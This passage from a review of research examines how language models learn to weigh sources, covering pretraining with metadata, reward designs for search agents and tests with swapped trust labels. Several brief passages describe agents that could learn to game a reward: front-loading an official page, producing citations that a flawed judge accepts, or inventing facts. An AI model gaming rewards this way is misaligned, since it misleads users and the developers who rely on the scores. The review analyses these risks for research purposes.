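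This takes little compute, since each run took less than an hour on one graphics card. But the student picks up the teacher's preferences, good or bad. If the original Gemma favored press releases over papers, the student would too. The student also trained only on exact copies, so the method may not work on news stories that reword a press release.

### Learning about sources during pretraining

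In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers usually leave out the source of each text. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in language models, suggests that models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

One remedy is to restore each text's source during training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe a method called MeCo. They put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A small model trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, the same as a model trained normally on 50% more text.

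The domains also let users steer the model. On one set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This shows that the model had learned what kind of text to expect from each site, which isn't the same as learning whom to believe. Meaningless codes worked in place of the addresses, so the addresses seem to help mainly by grouping pages from the same site. Gao and colleagues didn't test which site the model follows when two disagree.

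In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that marking text by origin improved results on long prompts but not on short ones, because the models became worse at working out the kind of text from a few words.

Khalifa and colleagues (2024) used a method called source-aware training, which gives each document its own identifier so that a model can name the document behind an answer. This would help a model attribute its answers more than it would help it judge which sources to trust. *The SMeL Test* describes the models from this line of work as small proofs of concept.

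Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, offer more direct evidence that models can learn which sources to believe. They replaced famous people's names with made-up aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Some texts were questions and answers about an alias, for example that "xyz" was a queen. Others stated who the alias was, for example Cleopatra, and began with one of two random strings, each standing for a source. The first source's statements were always consistent with the answers, while the second's never were.

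The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources about new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, it was more likely to answer as if the first source's statements were true. This tendency came from ordinary next-word training, without any reward for it. The effect was small but stronger in larger models.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found a result they can't explain. When they asked the model directly who each alias was, it did better on statements from a completely new source than on those from the reliable one.

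A more worrying result for source weighting is that when the good source was usually but not always right, the model absorbed that source's false statements more readily than the bad source's true ones. A model that had learned to favor a journal in this way might accept the journal's mistakes over a correct blog post.

During pretraining, the model also learned which sources help predict other text, and on the web this may have little to do with which sources are accurate. If ten newspapers copy a press release about a research paper, the release helps predict their stories more than the paper does. Pretraining could then teach a model to trust the release. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

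### Rewards for search agents

In reinforcement learning, the model searches and answers, a person or program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. What the model learns about sources depends on what this score, called the reward, measures.

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early model that browsed the web, learned partly from human judgements. People compared pairs of answers along with their references, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. A rater who noticed a poor source could choose the other answer. But a single choice gives the model very little information about whether the source, the facts or the writing was at fault.

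Search agents from 2025 mostly learned from automatic rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists many of them. Search-R1 gets a reward only if its answer exactly matches the reference, so a correct date gets the same reward whether it comes from a forum post or an archive. R-Search has a reward named "evidence quality", but it only measures whether a model can reach the right answer from the retrieved text, so a digest that contains the answer would get full marks.

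Newer rewards also consider citations. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final answer lets agents take shortcuts and invent facts, and it adds a reward for reasoning that cites evidence. *STAMP* (2026) gives credit to the search or page visit that first turned up the evidence. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains an agent that writes long reports, with the reward

0.70 × report quality + 0.15 × citations + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × searches + 0.05 × length

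Sixty percent of the citation score, or 9% of the total score, depends on whether the cited pages support the claims. The formula has no separate term for source quality, so accurately repeating the coffee digest gets the same citation score as accurately reporting the paper.

In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), one part of the reward depends on how many citations a report has and how evenly they are spread. If all the links are valid, six well-spaced citations of digests would earn the maximum of 1, while a single citation of the right paper could earn at most 0.79. *SOAR* (2026) has "source-aware" training in its full title, but it uses "source" to distinguish retrieved evidence from the model's memory, not good websites from bad ones.

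Researchers score source quality when they evaluate agents, and a developer could turn those scores into rewards. *DREAM* (2026) has an LLM judge rate each cited website from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, and unverified blogs 1 to 3. In SourceBench, Jin and colleagues give major news outlets the same top mark for authority as universities. Either scheme would give the coffee press release a top mark, as CiteTrace's matrix does.

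A model can also learn to exploit a scoring formula. *JADE* (2026) sorts sources into four tiers and weights them by position, with 1 for the first source, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. The first of three sources therefore accounts for 55% of the score. This weighting may be harmless in an evaluation, but an agent trained on it could learn to put an official page first and take its claims from the other two sources.

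### A reward for independent evidence

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) published the reward that comes closest to one for source quality, in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. They examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had already passed an automatic check for correctness. In 85 of them, the main claim had several citations, but the cited pages didn't trace back to at least two independent origins, a flaw that a reward for correct answers would not have penalized.

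Their reward runs an answer through up to six checks and stops at the first failure.

| Check | What the answer has to do | Reward if it fails here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a relevant page for its main claim | 0 |
| 2 | Cite at least two pages that support the claim | 0.17 |
| 3 | Have support from at least two independent origins | 0.33 |
| 4 | Notice any conflict between the sources | 0.50 |
| 5 | State an agreed claim without over- or understating it, or attribute each side of a conflict | 0.67 |
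| 6 | In a conflict, weigh authority, date and consistency | 0.83 |

An answer that passes every applicable check scores 1. Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to apply the checks, and it gave the correct result for 84% of test answers. They then used it to train a larger model, which worked from fixed search results and learned only how to write the answer. The larger model's average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a seven-point version of the scale, with a different model as judge.

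Most of that improvement seems to come from learning to cite more pages. Before training, 228 of the 512 test answers failed one of the first two checks, and afterwards only 24 did. Among the answers that passed both, the average rose only from 4.16 to 4.34, and the share with independent support rose from 57% to 65%. This comparison is rough because the group after training includes questions that the model failed before training. It still suggests that the deeper skills improved much less than the headline figure did.

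The reward also works badly for some questions. If a user asks what the coffee study found, the best answer may cite only the paper, but that answer would score 0.17. Adding the press release would raise the score to 0.33, even though it contains no new evidence. An answer citing two independent blogs that agree could score 1, because authority counts only when sources conflict. An answer citing only a systematic review of 30 trials would score 0.17, the same as one citing any other single page. Critics of fixed rankings would welcome the emphasis on independent corroboration, but a developer who wants models to use papers or reviews would need to change the second and third checks.

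No published reward appears to pay an agent for opening the study behind a retelling and correcting the retelling's errors.

### Testing with swapped labels

A trained model may do well on a test by following source ratings without reading the documents. In the fake-news questions that Pan and colleagues used, false articles had low source ratings and true ones had high ratings, so the ratings alone showed which articles to believe. A better test adds true claims from weak sources and false claims from strong ones. If the more trusted source is right in 90 of 100 conflicts, a model that always follows it scores 90%. If the test is balanced so that the more trusted source is right in only half of the conflicts, the same model scores 50%. Testers should report results separately for cases where the ratings are misleading, because following the better source is still sensible when a model has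 no way to check the claim.

In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) ran an even more direct test by swapping the "high" and "low" trust labels on evidence for 1,584 claims while keeping the text the same. In their view, a label should affect a fact-checker's confidence and whether it searches further, but the text should decide the verdict. The models almost always adjusted their confidence and searching as intended, but Qwen3 models also changed 4–23% of their confident verdicts.

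For example, one model had accepted, based on figures from the US immigration agency ICE, a claim that the agency removed thousands of gang members. When the label on the agency's website changed from high to low, the model answered that it didn't have enough information. Most of the changes were like this, and they are defensible because a reader who can't check a figure has reason to doubt it if the source is unreliable. Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" are harder to justify, and they made up 13–40% of the changes in the main test.

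Reinforcement learning can make a model more dependent on labels even if the labels aren't part of the reward. In the main test, it raised the share of changed verdicts in an 8-billion-parameter model from 10.5% to 15.0%, with little change in accuracy. The training data may have contributed, because every claim in it with a low-trust source was false. But that doesn't obviously explain why the extra changes all involved "not enough information" or why reversals became rarer.

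Su and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with swapped ones, keeping the correct verdict the same. This cut the share of confident verdicts that changed from 8.9% to 7.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model but had no detectable effect in the 8-billion-parameter model. The training was short and used only 311 claims, so a longer run might work better. Stating the rule in the prompt raised the smaller model's rate to 20.0%, probably because the prompt also advised against committing to a verdict on low-trust evidence alone.

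A test should also include kinds of source that were absent from training, as Schuster and colleagues did with government agencies and social media. Otherwise a model could pass by memorising a ranking of newspapers. The test should include sources of medium credibility as well. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests agents on invented websites with set levels of credibility, left these out because models struggled in pilot runs to distinguish them from the others. Omitting them makes the results clearer, but many sources of science news, including press releases, have medium credibility.

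### A matched set for the coffee study

For scientific findings, the most informative test would use the paper, press release, news story and digest about one study, along with altered versions of them. The model would get the full texts, since it can't recognise a disguised paper from one sentence. Each time, it would answer the question "Does coffee make you sleep less?"

| What the model receives | A good answer | What a failure would suggest |
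|---|---|---|
| The paper | Middle-aged adults who drank coffee after 3 p.m. slept 20 minutes less, but coffee may not be the cause | The model exaggerates on its own |
| The digest | A digest claims that coffee harms sleep, but it gives no evidence | The model repeats weak sources as fact |
| All four texts | The paper's finding, with its caveat | The retellings outweigh the paper |
| All four texts, with the names of the journal and the digest's publisher swapped | The paper's finding, with its caveat | The model follows names instead of evidence |
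| The press release and an accurate blog post about the paper | The correlation, with a note that the university goes further | The model always trusts the institution |
| A version of the paper whose abstract claims that coffee cuts sleep | The correlation, with a note that the methods can't support the abstract's claim | The model trusts an abstract without checking the methods |
| A randomised trial in which coffee shortened sleep, with its own retellings | In this trial, coffee shortened sleep | The model adds the same caveat to every study |

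The test needs the last row because a model that had learned to add "but this may not be the cause" to every answer would otherwise pass most of it. Developers who prefer systematic reviews to single studies could add a review that found no effect and check which of the two the model leads with.

Each answer should get separate marks for the age group, the time of day, the size of the difference and the strength of the causal claim, because an average would hide an error in any one of them. "Afternoon coffee cuts middle-aged adults' sleep by 20 minutes" gets the first three right and would score 75% overall, even though it repeats the press office's error about causation.

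One matched set can't show whether training worked. If a model keeps the caveat in 70% of answers before training and 80% afterwards, a researcher would need about 290 studies for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions. The collections that Sumner, Bratton and their colleagues built already link hundreds of papers to their press releases and news stories, but models may have seen many of those texts in training, so recent studies would be safer. A developer who also trains on matched sets needs to keep all the texts about one study in either the training data or the test.

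### Checking the whole chain

Existing benchmarks cover parts of this. DeepWeb-Bench, by Xie and colleagues, labels the sources behind its reference answers from T1 to T4.

| Tier | Sources | Where the coffee texts might fit |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Primary filings, official disclosures and final regulations | Press release, if it counts as an official disclosure |
| T2 | Research with published methods and formal datasets | Paper |
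| T3 | Reputable media and brokers' reports | News story |
| T4 | Informal or unverified sources | Digest |

This order suits questions about companies, but for a scientific finding it could rank a university's press release above the paper. Xie and colleagues also record whether the sources behind a reference answer agree, disagree or come from only one publisher, but these labels don't cover the pages that a model used. The model is scored on its figure and how it worked it out, so one that found the right number on a forum could score as well as one that read the company's filing.

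*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reported that no benchmark checked the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage in the source, and the source's reliability. Checking each link separately can't show how many claims pass every check. If 80% of claims pass each of four checks, anywhere from 20% to 80% could pass all four, depending on how much the failures overlap.

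The reward model that Zhao and colleagues published in October covers more than earlier tests because it checks citations, the independence of sources and, where sources conflict, their authority. Automatic checks can be wrong, however. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark on which even specially trained judges levelled off at a score of about 80% when deciding whether a source supports a claim. An agent trained against such a judge could learn to produce the kinds of citation that the judge wrongly accepts.

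When the cited page is a second-hand account of a study, a benchmark would also have to compare the answer with the original paper, because the page may misreport the study.
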